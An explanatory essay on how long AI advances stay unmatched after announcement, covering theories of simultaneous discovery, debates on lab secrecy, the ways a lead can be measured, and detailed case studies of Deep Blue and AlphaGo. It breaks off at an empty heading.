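# AI advances that rivals took a long time to match after they were announced

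## The claim that ideas are in the air, and how a lead is measured

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, a lead is the time between one organisation's public announcement of an advance and the day another organisation first matches it. Some leads have lasted weeks and others years, and a few have no measurable end because nobody seriously tried to catch up. The length of a lead matters to companies because it determines how long they can sell something nobody else has, and to governments because a rival state may soon have the same thing.

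Many people expect leads to be short because they think research ideas are "in the air", meaning that once the groundwork exists, several groups will reach the same discovery at about the same time. This view is much older than AI, and the usual evidence for it comes from the history of science and invention.

Most of the AI systems whose leads people argue about are neural networks. A neural network is a computer program that turns an input (a board position, a sentence) into an output (a move, the next word) through a very large number of simple multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by, called weights, are set by training, not chosen by a programmer. In training, a computer repeatedly runs the network on examples or practice games, measures how far its outputs fall short, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Researchers measure the total arithmetic this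 takes, called training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. After training, the weights are stored in a file. Anyone who obtains the file can run the system on suitable computers. Without it, matching the system requires building and training another one.

### Simultaneous inventions

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, Scheele and Priestley both discovered oxygen in 1774, Bell and Gray both invented the telephone in 1876, and four observers discovered sunspots in 1611. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and that it doesn't depend on any single inventor.

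The sociologist Robert K. Merton took the idea further in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), which used "multiples" for discoveries that several people make independently and "singletons" for those that only one person makes. Merton treated multiples, rather than singletons, as the normal case. In a passage that the blog essay *Classics in Historiography of Science* reproduces, he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that look like singletons. In his account, a scientific genius does alone what a considerable number of lesser scientists would otherwise have done between them. Others would therefore make the same discoveries without the genius, but it might take them a while.

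Ogburn and Thomas allowed long gaps between discoveries they counted as simultaneous. Their list pairs Napier's publication of logarithms in 1614 with Bürgi's in 1620, and Kant's nebular hypothesis of 1755 with Laplace's of 1796. By that standard, an AI company that needed two years to match a competitor would easily count as a simultaneous inventor. The historical thesis can therefore be true even if leads of a year or two are common, and a year or two is a long time in a commercial race.

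Two years after the first paper, Merton (1963) wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody had yet identified well. Historians see the scientists who made a discovery but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed, so they can't say how many people of what ability it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. Merton warned that if fewer groups work on a problem, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable", at least for some time.

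A list of multiple independent discoveries also shows only that they can happen, not how often, as the economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* He looked for studies that measured the rate. In a 1966 survey by Hagstrom of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If people are on average halfway through a project when surveyed, the chance of being beaten over a whole project is about 2.5%. Hill and Stein got 2.9%, using a databank in which structural biologists deposit nearly all their protein models.

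Clancy then asks what such figures imply for an idea that its discoverer abandons. If the chance that somebody else publishes it in any one year is *p*, the chance that nobody has done so after *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After twenty years, that is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, if *p* is 2%, and about 54% if *p* is 3%. At either rate, most abandoned ideas would still be unpublished, which differs greatly from Merton's view.

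Clancy names two weak points in the calculation. The yearly chance may not stay constant, since a gap may become easier to see as the field around it develops. The figures also average over ordinary papers, most of which nobody else had reason to write. He concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big. A program that can beat the world champion at a famous game is such an idea, so the 2–3% rate probably understates how many rivals the project would have.

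### What the view implies for secrecy

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) apply the in-the-air view to AI. They quote Merton on singletons and argue that technologies appear soon after they become possible, no matter who is working on them. Their AI example is GPT-4, OpenAI's language model (a neural network that produces text). They infer from the chip maker Nvidia's revenue that the computing power to train such a model first became available around 2020, and they note that OpenAI trained GPT-4 just two years later.

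The example gives only part of the evidence needed to show that ideas are in the air. The two-year gap between when the system became possible and when the first one appeared shows how quickly one company took the opportunity. We also need to know when somebody else built the second system, and Barnett and his co-authors don't give that date. They also have a stake in the answer, because they write for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate entire jobs, and the essay ends by inviting engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable".

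If they are right, guarding an idea gains a company little time, because rivals will soon have it too. Buck and Anders reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Their median guess is that access to one company's private information is worth about as much, for safety work, as seeing 2.5 months into the future. They doubt that AI companies have much "secret sauce", mainly because models with publicly released weights trail the private ones by only a modest distance, despite less training compute and worse data. They caution in a footnote that developers of the public models have probably relied on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers can keep pace this way without knowing the methods behind those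 outputs, so the gap between models would understate the gap in knowledge.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the opposite case in June 2024 in *Lock down the labs*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*. He granted that the basic ideas had long been public, and that many companies had good models for that reason. But the leading laboratories had stopped publishing, and he expected their methods to diverge. He thought a rival without a laboratory's well-guarded secrets could come to need 10 to 100 times as much compute to get the same result. He accepted that strict security would slow a laboratory down, but thought American laboratories would be better off working at 90% speed and keeping their results secret than working at full speed and having every result leak. This was a forecast about methods the laboratories were still developing. The tradeoff only makes sense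 if the secrets stay scarce long enough for their benefits to make up for the slowdown.

### Having an idea and having a working system

Part of this disagreement comes from using the word "secret" for both an idea and a working system. The idea is that a certain kind of network, trained in a certain way, will work. Turning it into a system also takes training data, settings that keep a long training run from failing, software that makes thousands of chips work together, and money for the chips. Someone can learn the idea in one conversation and may still need two years and a large budget to make it work. Aschenbrenner makes the same distinction when he guesses that only dozens of people at a laboratory need the key implementation details of a breakthrough, while a larger number need the high-level idea.

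In the late 1940s, officials in Washington argued over which information about the atomic bomb to guard. The historian Michael Gordin, quoted in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, writes that General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, cared most about the advanced technical secrets. Groves's opponents thought that even the general outline was very valuable, because it would save a rival time.

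In wartime nuclear research, both sides had the same idea, but one kept a key measurement secret. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite would serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that a chain reaction can continue. His colleague Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. German physicists also knew about fission and graphite, but Walther Bothe measured graphite wrongly in early 1941. Without Fermi's figure to check against, the German project turned to heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner thinks this doomed the German effort, though that may give too much weight to one measurement.

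A laboratory can therefore hold a long lead in working systems even if every rival had the idea from the start. For any particular advance, the dates help show whether rivals lacked the idea or the ability to make it work. If rivals had published the same approach before the announcement, or if the announcing laboratory described its method in full and others still needed years, lack of the idea can't have held them back. If rivals caught up within weeks of learning how the method worked, it probably did. Laboratories can misjudge what their rivals know. Buck and Anders report hearing that OpenAI was secretive about a way of rewarding models for working through problems in written steps, while wrongly assuming that other companies already knew about it.

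### Four dates

Four dates matter in the life of an advance:

- internal completion, when the laboratory has the system working;
- announcement, when the public learns of it;
- first match, when another organisation's system equals it on a stated test;
- open match, when there is an equal whose program or weights outsiders can obtain and run.

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory called Alder finishes a translation program on 1 January 2031 and announces it on 1 July 2031. A competitor, Birch, demonstrates an equally good program on 1 January 2032 but does not release it. On 1 January 2033, a university group releases the weights of a third program that performs as well.

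| Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | First match | 6 months |
| Internal completion | First match | 12 months |
| Internal completion | Open match | 24 months |

People can correctly say that Alder was six months ahead or two years ahead, depending on what they measure. A customer choosing between suppliers needs the six-month figure. Someone asking how long Alder was the only one with the ability needs the twelve-month figure. A researcher with no budget, or a government worried about who can run such a program unsupervised, needs to know when the open match came. "Lead" on its own means the time from announcement to first match, since both events are normally on the public record.

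The six months between Alder's completion and its announcement are a hidden lead. Hidden leads can be substantial, but they are hard to study from outside because the starting date becomes public late or never. Buck and Anders estimate that GPT-4's hidden lead was about seven months, counting from the end of its main phase of training, and say that OpenAI kept o1, a later model, secret for ten months. They think competition has since shortened such delays, but expect them to grow again if one company gets so far ahead that it feels no pressure to release.

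Rivals also finish their work before they announce it. If Birch had its program working in October 2031 and spent three months preparing a launch, then the real gap between the two laboratories, measured from completion to completion, was nine months.

Competitors also learn from an announcement that the thing can be done, and often roughly how. Clancy notes that in academic science this tends to stop people from looking for the same result, since the credit has already been taken. In a commercial field it can instead lead several companies to start work at once. A match a year after the announcement is weak evidence of independent discovery, but a match after two weeks is much better evidence, because a large system takes longer than that to build and the rival must have started before hearing the news.

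### What counts as a match

For games, a direct contest between the two systems is about the most convincing evidence there is, provided that both have comparable hardware and time per move. But a contest requires the original program, which the laboratory may have retired or never let outsiders use.

A benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems with an agreed way of scoring, avoids this problem because two systems can take the same test years apart. Benchmarks have their own faults. The answers may leak into the training data of later systems, which then score well from memory. When both systems get nearly everything right, the test no longer shows which is better. And a system can equal another on four tests but do much worse on a fifth, in which case the date of the match depends on which tests were picked. It is safest to use the test that the original claim was based on.

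Replication is a deliberate attempt to rebuild a particular system from its published description. It is the best test of whether the description was enough, so it gives the most direct evidence of what was scarce. A failed replication is harder to interpret, because the paper may have left out something important or the replicators may have had less training compute. A success five years later may owe as much to cheaper chips as to the paper.

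### Leads that cannot be read

Statisticians call an observation censored when they know only that it exceeds some value. If a patient leaves a medical study after three years, the researchers know only that she survived at least that long. Some leads in AI are censored in the same way. Sometimes an organisation announces a system and moves on, and no competitor thinks matching it is worth the cost. In other cases a rival may well have an equal system, but nobody runs the test again.

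Even a gap of five or ten years isn't enough to put such cases at the top of a table of long leads, because the advance may have been very hard to equal or nobody may have wanted to equal it. Merton's complaint about missing records applies here. Companies rarely publish their failures, so the public record looks the same whether a rival spent two years on a private attempt and gave up or never began, although the two would lead to opposite conclusions about how difficult the advance was to match.

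## Deep Blue and the years before ordinary computers caught up

IBM built the chess computer Deep Blue to beat the world champion. Garry Kasparov, who held the title, beat an earlier version 4–2 in February 1996 but lost the six-game rematch in New York 3½–2½ on 11 May 1997. IBM then retired the machine. More than nine years passed before another computer, running a commercial program on PC processors, won a match against a reigning champion.

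A nine-year lead would be very long, but Deep Blue never played any later programs, so only indirect evidence can show when they became as strong.

### How the machine chose a move

A chess program looks ahead by building a tree of its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on. Programmers count the tree's depth in half-moves, each a single move by one side. An evaluation function scores each position at the bottom of the tree by how far ahead or behind the program is, usually in pawns. The program then works back up, giving each position the highest score among the positions that can follow if it is the program's turn, or the lowest if it is the opponent's, since the opponent will choose the most damaging reply. Hsu (1999), who designed Deep Blue's chess chips, credits this scheme to Claude Shannon, who outlined it in 1949.

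A typical chess position offers 30 to 40 legal moves. If every position offers 35, looking twelve half-moves ahead leads to 35¹² final positions, or about 3 × 10¹⁸. At 126 million positions a second, Deep Blue would have needed more than 800 years to score them all.

Alpha-beta search gets the same answer as a full search from a much smaller tree. Suppose the program has found that move A leaves the game level at worst. It starts on move B and finds that the first reply it examines wins the program's queen for the opponent. It can then drop B, because B is already worse than A and it doesn't need to know how much worse. If the program tries the best moves first, it needs to examine only about the square root of the full number of positions. For twelve half-moves that is about 2 billion, which Deep Blue could search in 15 seconds. If it tries the worst moves first, it saves nothing.

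A search that stops at a fixed depth can stop in the middle of an exchange. If the last half-move is a queen taking a pawn, the evaluation function counts the extra pawn but doesn't account for the opponent taking the queen on the next move. Quiescence search continues past the limit with captures, and in Deep Blue with some checks as well, until the position is stable enough to score. Hsu cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search did as well as one that searched four half-moves deeper without it. Quiescence search examines two to four times as many positions, while searching four half-moves deeper can require examining up to a thousand times as many.

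Deep Blue was an IBM supercomputer with 30 processors, each controlling 16 chess chips, for a total of 480 chips. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes how the machine divided its search into three layers. One processor, the master, searched the first few half-moves and passed the resulting positions to the other processors. They searched a few half-moves further and passed their positions to the chips, which did the last few and the quiescence search. In Hsu's example of a twelve half-move search, each layer covers four half-moves, and the number of positions grows about a thousandfold from one layer to the next. The software on the processors therefore handled less than 1% of the positions but controlled two-thirds of the depth.

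Each of Deep Blue's 480 chips searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. A chip contained an 8 × 8 grid of circuits, one for each square of the board, which worked out all the legal moves at once. Hsu estimated that a general-purpose processor would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what the chip did for a single position. With all the chips constantly busy, the machine would have reached about a billion positions a second. It averaged only 126 million in searches longer than a minute during the 1997 match, because it is hard to divide a search among hundreds of processors without leaving many of them idle. IBM's *Deep Blue*, a page on the company's history, gives a round figure of 200 million, which is close to the machine's speed in quiet positions.

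In three minutes, Deep Blue searched to an average full-width depth of 12.2 half-moves, meaning that it examined every line to that depth except those that alpha-beta search had shown to be irrelevant. It searched some lines much deeper. When a player had only one good move, or very few, the program gave that side a fraction of a credit. Once a side had more than two credits, the program converted the excess, rounded up, into extra half-moves of search on that line, so 2.5 credits added one half-move and 3.25 added two. A single forced move changed little, but a chain of them, as in a long attack on the king, could extend the search to about 40 half-moves.

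The evaluation function recognised about 8,000 features, ranging from a certain piece on a certain square to combinations of several facts. The value of a rook on a file, for example, depended on which side had pawns there, how well the enemy guarded the far end, and how close the file was to the centre. A rook blocked by its own side's pawn got about half the value of an open file if that pawn could capture an enemy pawn and so might clear the file. Campbell and colleagues say this feature was critical in the second game of the 1997 match. They set most of the values by hand and could adjust them between games.

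### Which parts were already public

Rivals could have read about most of these methods years before the match. Campbell and colleagues say that Deep Blue relied on ideas from earlier programs, including quiescence search and a table of positions already examined, so that it didn't have to search them again when it reached them through a different order of moves. Hsu calls all modern chess programs clones, in one way or another, of Chess 4.5, a program from the late 1970s. Deep Blue's circuits for generating moves were derived from a chip that Hsu described in print in 1987, which was in turn derived from Belle, a chess machine that Bell Laboratories had running by the early 1980s.

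Experts disagreed about how far the approach would go. In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, Regan recalls two forecasts from 1990. Hans Berliner and colleagues concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce world championship chess in the foreseeable future. Hsu and colleagues expected a search of 14 or 15 half-moves to reach an Elo rating of 3400. Kasparov's rating in 1997 was about 2815, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect about 76% of the points. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, co-authored both forecasts. Regan judges that Deep Blue ended up somewhere between the two.

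Deep Blue was new mostly because of its engineering, which was on a scale nobody had tried. The team's first machine, ChipTest, searched 50,000 positions a second with one chip in 1986. Deep Blue's chess chip took three years to design, and after the 1996 defeat the team redesigned its evaluation function and more than doubled the number of chips. Earlier researchers had worked with much slower machines, so they had left little guidance on how to use so much speed. Campbell and colleagues estimated that the full system was only about 8% efficient in sharp positions and 12% in quiet ones.

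Deep Blue's designers also left out null-move pruning, a publicly known technique that might have helped. A program using it tests what happens if the side to move passes its turn. If that side still stands well enough, the program skips most of the search along that line. The designers thought the early evidence for pruning was too weak to build it into their hardware, but later conceded that it might have improved the search significantly. Regan credits much of the later progress in chess software to null moves and to searching less promising moves less deeply.

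In 1997, PC programmers therefore had the basic idea but lacked the chips and, to some extent, the chess knowledge built into them. Early that year, a hardware fault slowed a single chess chip to between 7% and 14% of its normal speed, about as fast as the best commercial program ran on a 180 MHz Pentium Pro. The slowed chip played ten games against two top commercial programs on such PCs and won them all, which speed can't explain. Hsu warns, though, that the chip kept exploiting the same positional weaknesses, so the score overstates how much stronger it was in general.

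### The later matches

Deep Fritz was the multiprocessor version of Fritz, a program sold by the German company ChessBase. In October 2002 it drew an eight-game match 4–4 in Bahrain with Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title in 2000. According to ChessBase, Deep Fritz ran on eight 900 MHz Pentium III processors. A few months later Kasparov, still the top-rated player, drew 3–3 in New York with Deep Junior, an Israeli program that also ran on eight processors, according to Rediff (2003). In December 2006 a newer Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2 in Bonn.

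Scores depend on the opponent as well as the machine, so Regan also rated the moves themselves by comparing them with the choices of Rybka 3, a strong later program. His error margins cover two standard deviations.

| Match | Machine's score | Positions per second | Regan's rating of the machine's moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue v. Kasparov, 1997 | 3½–2½ | 126 million | 2850 ± 190 |
| Deep Fritz v. Kramnik, 2002 | 4–4 | about 3 million | 3055 ± 140 |
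| Deep Junior v. Kasparov, 2003 | 3–3 | about 3 million | 2855 ± 275 |
| Deep Fritz v. Kramnik, 2006 | 4–2 | about 9.5 million | 2985 ± 160 |

Deep Blue's win was a better result than the draws of 2002 and 2003, and ChessBase's *Kasparov vs Deep Junior ends in 3-3 draw* says that Junior failed to emulate Deep Blue's success. But Kasparov played unusually badly in 1997. Regan rates his moves in that match at 2585 and Kramnik's in 2002 at 2885, so Deep Fritz may have drawn with the stronger opponent. Kasparov also had no games by the 1997 machine to study, since it had played none before the match.

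In Regan's table, Deep Fritz's 2002 rating is 205 points higher than Deep Blue's, but the combined error margin on that difference is about 236, so Deep Blue could still have been the stronger. The first ratings to exceed Deep Blue's by more than the combined margin are from 2005, for Junior and a rival machine, Hydra. Even those are uncertain because, as Regan notes, his method measures similarity to Rybka 3, which could favour other PC programs over a machine built differently.

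The 2006 win is the clearest result, though it too has a flaw. The Washington Times (2006) reported that Kramnik overlooked a mate in one in the second game. If he had drawn that game and nothing else had changed, the score would have been 3½–2½, the same as Deep Blue's.

A direct match would have been more informative than any of this. A post in the forum thread *Is there any official information about that on the Internet ?* quotes the organisers of the 2002 match as saying that they invited IBM to enter Deep Blue against Deep Fritz and that IBM declined. Kramnik said that "Fritz is clearly stronger than Deep Blue, whatever the hardware." Kasparov replied that some of Deep Blue's play had been "close to perfection", according to ChessBase's *Garry Kasparov begs to differ* (2002). Neither was a neutral judge, because Kramnik was about to play Fritz and Kasparov had lost to Deep Blue. Fifteen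 years later Kasparov was less impressed. In an interview summarised in ChessBase's *Libro Garry Kasparov y Mig Greengard Deep Thinking 2017*, he said that modern programs need less than a minute to find a bad mistake by Deep Blue in game five and a win that Kasparov himself missed.

A rival system therefore first matched Deep Blue between October 2002 and December 2006, roughly five and a half to nine and a half years later. A publicly available system matched it at about the same time, because Fritz was a commercial product. The German weekly Jungle World described Kramnik's opponent in 2006 as a flat DVD-ROM running on a computer with two Intel Core 2 Duo processors.

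### Faster computers or better programs

The slowed chip gives an idea of how fast PC programs were in 1997. Between 7% and 14% of its normal speed is 140,000 to 350,000 positions a second. If 200,000 was typical, Deep Blue's 126 million was 630 times as fast, a gap of 9.3 doublings. If PC speed doubled every 18 months, faster hardware alone would have brought PC programs to Deep Blue's speed in about 14 years, or in 2011.

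Ordinary computers matched Deep Blue's strength long before they matched its speed of 126 million positions a second. Deep Fritz searched 9.46 million positions a second during one game in 2006, according to ChessBase's *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (6.1)*. That is 47 times the 1997 figure for an ordinary computer, so faster machines had closed 5.6 of the 9.3 doublings needed to match Deep Blue's speed. If Deep Fritz was then exactly as strong as Deep Blue, better software had to make up the remaining factor of 13. If it had already caught up in 2002, at 3 million positions a second, faster machines had contributed a factor of only 15, and software a factor of 42. Software's share thus depends heavily on which match counts as the catch-up, and on the assumption that the two programs' position counts are comparable.

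The depth of the searches suggests that the software gain came from better pruning. In that 2006 game, Deep Fritz reached 18 half-moves in 28 seconds, after about 265 million positions, so each extra half-move multiplied the number of positions by roughly three. For Deep Blue's three-minute searches, the multiple is about seven. The comparison overstates Fritz's advantage, because the position was an endgame, with fewer possible moves, and because a program that prunes doesn't examine everything down to the depth it reports. Still, better pruning would produce a difference of that size.

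### Running a modern program at old speeds

Another way to separate the effects of software and hardware is to run a recent program as slowly as an old computer would. A LessWrong contributor called hippke did this with Stockfish 8, an open-source program from 2016. The first version of the experiment, *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), concluded that Stockfish would have reached Kasparov's level on a 100 MHz 486 processor, which went on sale in 1994. It estimated the speed of old machines from general processor benchmarks.

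The revised version, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), used measured Stockfish speeds on old processors and gave enough detail for others to repeat the test. hippke began with a published rating of 3302 for Stockfish 8 on a PC that examined 17.5 million positions per move. The program then played hundreds of games against a copy of itself with half the thinking time, which gave the rating lost by halving. Repeating this twelve times produced a ladder, of which these are some of the rungs:

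| Positions per move | Rating |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 |
| 137,000 | 2977 |
| 68,000 | 2802 |
| 17,000 | 2439 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

Stockfish reaches Kasparov's level, a rating of about 2860, when it searches between 68,000 and 137,000 positions per move. Deep Blue examined about 23 billion in three minutes, more than 150,000 times as many. hippke concluded that Stockfish would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary PC of 1997, whereas the PC programs actually in use did not reach that level until around 2006. The figures could support an even earlier date, because a 75 MHz Pentium of 1995 ran Stockfish at 6,200 positions a second, or about 140,000 in the 22.5 seconds per move that the baseline rating assumes. But hippke warns that the matching of speeds to years before 2000 could be wrong by a factor of a few.

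The ratings are also open to question because they come from games between computers. Regan points out that these games don't connect to the human rating scale, so a 2860 on one scale need not equal a 2860 on the other. Commenters noticed that a similar experiment with another program, Houdini 3, gave a differently shaped curve, and hippke agreed that the result depends on the program. The 2020 test also kept memory constant, though old PCs had much less of it.

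A more serious difficulty is that some of what the experiment counts as better software also depended on faster hardware. Stockfish's developers test each change by playing thousands of fast games, and Regan says programmers now set the weights in their evaluation functions by massive testing of this kind. Nobody had the computers for that in 1997, so although a PC of that year might have been able to run Stockfish, its owner couldn't have found out how to write it.

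hippke also tried the reverse, giving old software more computing power, in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). Rebel 6.0, a program from the 1990s, lost all 1,000 of its games against Stockfish, which made the gap impossible to measure. A comparison within one family worked better. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much computing power to equal Stockfish 13, from 2021, while good home processors had become only about eight times as fast in those years. From this hippke attributed 30–50% of the rating gain to hardware and 50–70% to software. All the games were very fast ones, of 30 seconds or less, so the split might differ at tournament speed.

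Regan also mentions a test in which a modern program on a smartphone decisively beat a ten-year-old program running on hardware fifty times as fast. The factors of 13 to 42 for the years after Deep Blue are therefore about what one would expect from a decade of work on chess software.

### A rating series without Deep Blue

*Historic trends in chess AI*, by the research organisation AI Impacts, looks for sudden jumps in chess strength in the ratings kept by the Swedish Chess Computer Association. The association plays programs against each other on standard hardware and rates them from thousands of games. Between 1984 and 2018, the top rating never jumped by as much as ten years of normal progress. The largest jump noted, in 2008, equalled four years of normal progress, and part of it came from the association's move to faster computers.

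The series is a good measure of PC programs, but it omits Deep Blue, the biggest advance of the period. The association rates software that it can install on its own machines, and much of Deep Blue's strength came from 480 chips that only IBM had. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the first program on the list to pass the highest human rating was Rybka 1.2, which reached 2902 in 2006. If the association had tested Deep Blue in 1997 and found it at Kasparov's level, the list would have shown a jump of about nine years, just under the ten-year threshold.

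AI Impacts also cautions that winning one match doesn't show that Deep Blue had a higher rating than Kasparov. Six games are too few for that. Hsu calculated a performance rating of about 2875 from the match but said nobody should take it too seriously.

### The chip nobody built

Companies could have matched Deep Blue's speed long before PCs did. Hsu made the 1997 chips with an old manufacturing process, whose smallest features measured 0.6 microns, and spent little effort on making them fast. In 1999 he estimated that a new design at 0.35 microns could search about 30 million positions a second, and that at 0.18 microns a single chip with four chess processors could sustain a higher speed than all of Deep Blue. He announced that he was founding a company to make a new chess chip for consumers, and thought a desktop computer with one might beat the world champion in a formal match as early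 as 2000.

No such match took place. The technical estimate looks reasonable, since four processors at 30 million positions a second each come to 120 million. But the Deep Blue team had already collected the Fredkin prize for beating the world champion, and a second machine to do it would have earned much less attention. A special chip was also a poor product, because its designers could not change the evaluation features after it was manufactured. A PC programmer could add a good idea the same week, and got a faster processor from Intel every year without paying for its development. By 2006 even the PC matches seemed to be losing their purpose. Monty Newborn, a computer scientist who helped organise the Bonn match, thought the match might end interest in further work on chess computers, according to Engadget's *Computer beats world chess champion, moving on to poker and go*.

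PC programmers, who were trying to beat world champions, took between five and a half and nine and a half years to equal IBM's result. That only partly shows how long Deep Blue's lead would have lasted against a rival with IBM's resources, because no such rival tried IBM's approach. If Hsu's estimate was right, a company willing to pay for the chip could have equalled Deep Blue in about three years.

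## AlphaGo and the first rivals to reach its level

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned London company DeepMind, won a match of the board game Go 4–1 in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human players and the winner of 18 international titles. Programmers had found Go much harder than chess, at which Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov almost nineteen years earlier. DeepMind had published a detailed account of how AlphaGo worked six weeks before the match, but the first rival to play at a comparable level still needed about a year.

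### Why chess methods did not work

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points, and each tries to surround more of the board. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, give about 250 legal moves for a typical position and 150 moves for a typical game, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. An even bigger obstacle was the evaluation function, the part of a program that estimates who is ahead. A chess program can get a fair idea by counting pieces, but counting stones helps a Go program very little, as Clark and Storkey (2014) point out in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, and programmers had failed to find rules that did much better.

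From 2006 they got around the problem with Monte Carlo tree search. To judge a position, the program plays the rest of the game many times with quick, partly random moves and counts how often each side wins. These quick games are called rollouts. The program records their results in a tree and uses them to steer later rollouts towards the moves that have done well so far.

By 2015 the best programs of this kind, Crazy Stone and Zen, played like strong amateurs. Both had reached amateur 6 dan on KGS, an online Go server. Amateurs rise through the kyu grades and then the dan grades, while professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. Against a professional, the programs needed handicap stones, which the weaker side puts on the board before the game starts.

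### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two kinds of neural network. A policy network gives each legal move in a position a probability, which narrows the search to a few good candidates. A value network predicts who will win from a position, so the program depends less on rollouts. Both are convolutional networks, a type developed for images, which apply the same small pattern detectors at every point of the board.

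DeepMind trained the networks in three stages:

1. The policy network learned to predict human moves from 28.4 million positions in games between strong amateurs on KGS. For each position, training raised the probability of the move the human had chosen. The most accurate version chose the same move as the human in 57.0% of positions it had not seen before. The one that played in matches was smaller and faster, and scored 55.4%.
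2. A copy of this network then played 1.28 million games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. If it won, training raised the probability of every move it had made, and if it lost, training lowered them. The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. Without any search, it also won 85% against Pachi, the strongest open-source program.
3. The improved copy played another 30 million games against itself, and the value network learned to predict the winner from one position in each.

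DeepMind kept AlphaGo's value network from memorising games, which could have made the network fail, by training it on only one position per game. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, so a network trained on whole games could recognise a game without learning why one side was winning. When DeepMind trained the network on whole human games, its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones. With one position from each self-play game, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

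During a game, AlphaGo ran thousands of simulations before each move. A simulation starts from the current position and works down the tree, at each step taking the move with the highest *Q* + *u*. *Q* is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The bonus *u* is

*u* = *c* × *P* × √(total visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to this move)

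where *P* is the policy network's probability for the move and *c* is a constant, which DeepMind set to 5.

Suppose the program has run 100 simulations from a position with two candidate moves. Move A has a probability of 0.4, 80 visits and an average result of 0.10, so its bonus is 0.25 and its total is 0.35. Move B has a probability of 0.1, 20 visits and an average result of 0.15, so its bonus is 0.24 and its total is 0.39. The next simulation tries B because its total is higher. The bonus shrinks as a move gets more visits, so the policy network guides the search at first and the simulation results gradually matter more.

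When a simulation reaches a position at the edge of the tree, AlphaGo scores it in two ways. The value network predicts the outcome, and a rollout plays the game to the end using a much simpler move predictor. This predictor matches the human player's move only 24.2% of the time, but it takes 2 microseconds per move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network. AlphaGo averages the two scores and updates every move on the path with the result. After the last simulation, it plays the move with the most visits.

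The search used the policy network from the first stage, even though the self-play version played better. Silver and colleagues think the first-stage network suited the search better because humans consider a variety of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on a single best one. The self-play version still produced the games used to train the value network.

### AlphaGo's results

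AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs while running on a single machine with 48 ordinary processors and 8 graphics processing units (GPUs, chips that do many simple calculations at once). When DeepMind gave the opponents four handicap stones, AlphaGo won 77% of games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi. A larger version, running on 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs, beat the single-machine version in 77% of games.

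The larger version played Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, from 5 to 9 October 2015. It won all five formal games, the first time a program had beaten a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. It also won three of five informal games played with much less thinking time. The two losses are a reason not to read too much into fast games.

DeepMind kept improving the program for another year and a half. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) describes the later versions and confirms the score against Lee Sedol. It also confirms that a version called Master won 60 straight games against top professionals online between 29 December 2016 and 4 January 2017. In May 2017, Master beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0, winning the first game by half a point. DeepMind (2017) also names Master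 as the version that beat him. DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition after that match.

| Version | Main chips | Results against humans | DeepMind's Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan Hui version | 176 GPUs | Fan Hui 5–0, October 2015 | 3,144 |
| Lee Sedol version | 48 TPUs | Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 | 3,739 |
| Master | 4 TPUs | Online professionals 60–0, winter 2016–17; Ke Jie 3–0, May 2017 | 4,858 |

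TPUs are chips that Google designed for neural networks. Master needed only a twelfth as many as the Lee Sedol version, so extra hardware can't explain why it was stronger. One reason is that it used a single network for both policy and value. Another is that this network was residual, meaning each block of layers adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it, which makes deep networks easier to train. In DeepMind's tests, each change added about 600 Elo points.

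Master was a much harder target for rivals than the Lee Sedol version. It was rated 1,119 points higher, which implies that it would lose fewer than one game in 500 against that version. The ratings come from games between programs at five seconds a move, so the gaps may differ against people. DeepMind also put the difference at three handicap stones. At the roughly 230 points per amateur rank that Silver and colleagues used in 2016, 1,119 points would be nearly five ranks.

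### Whether others had the same idea

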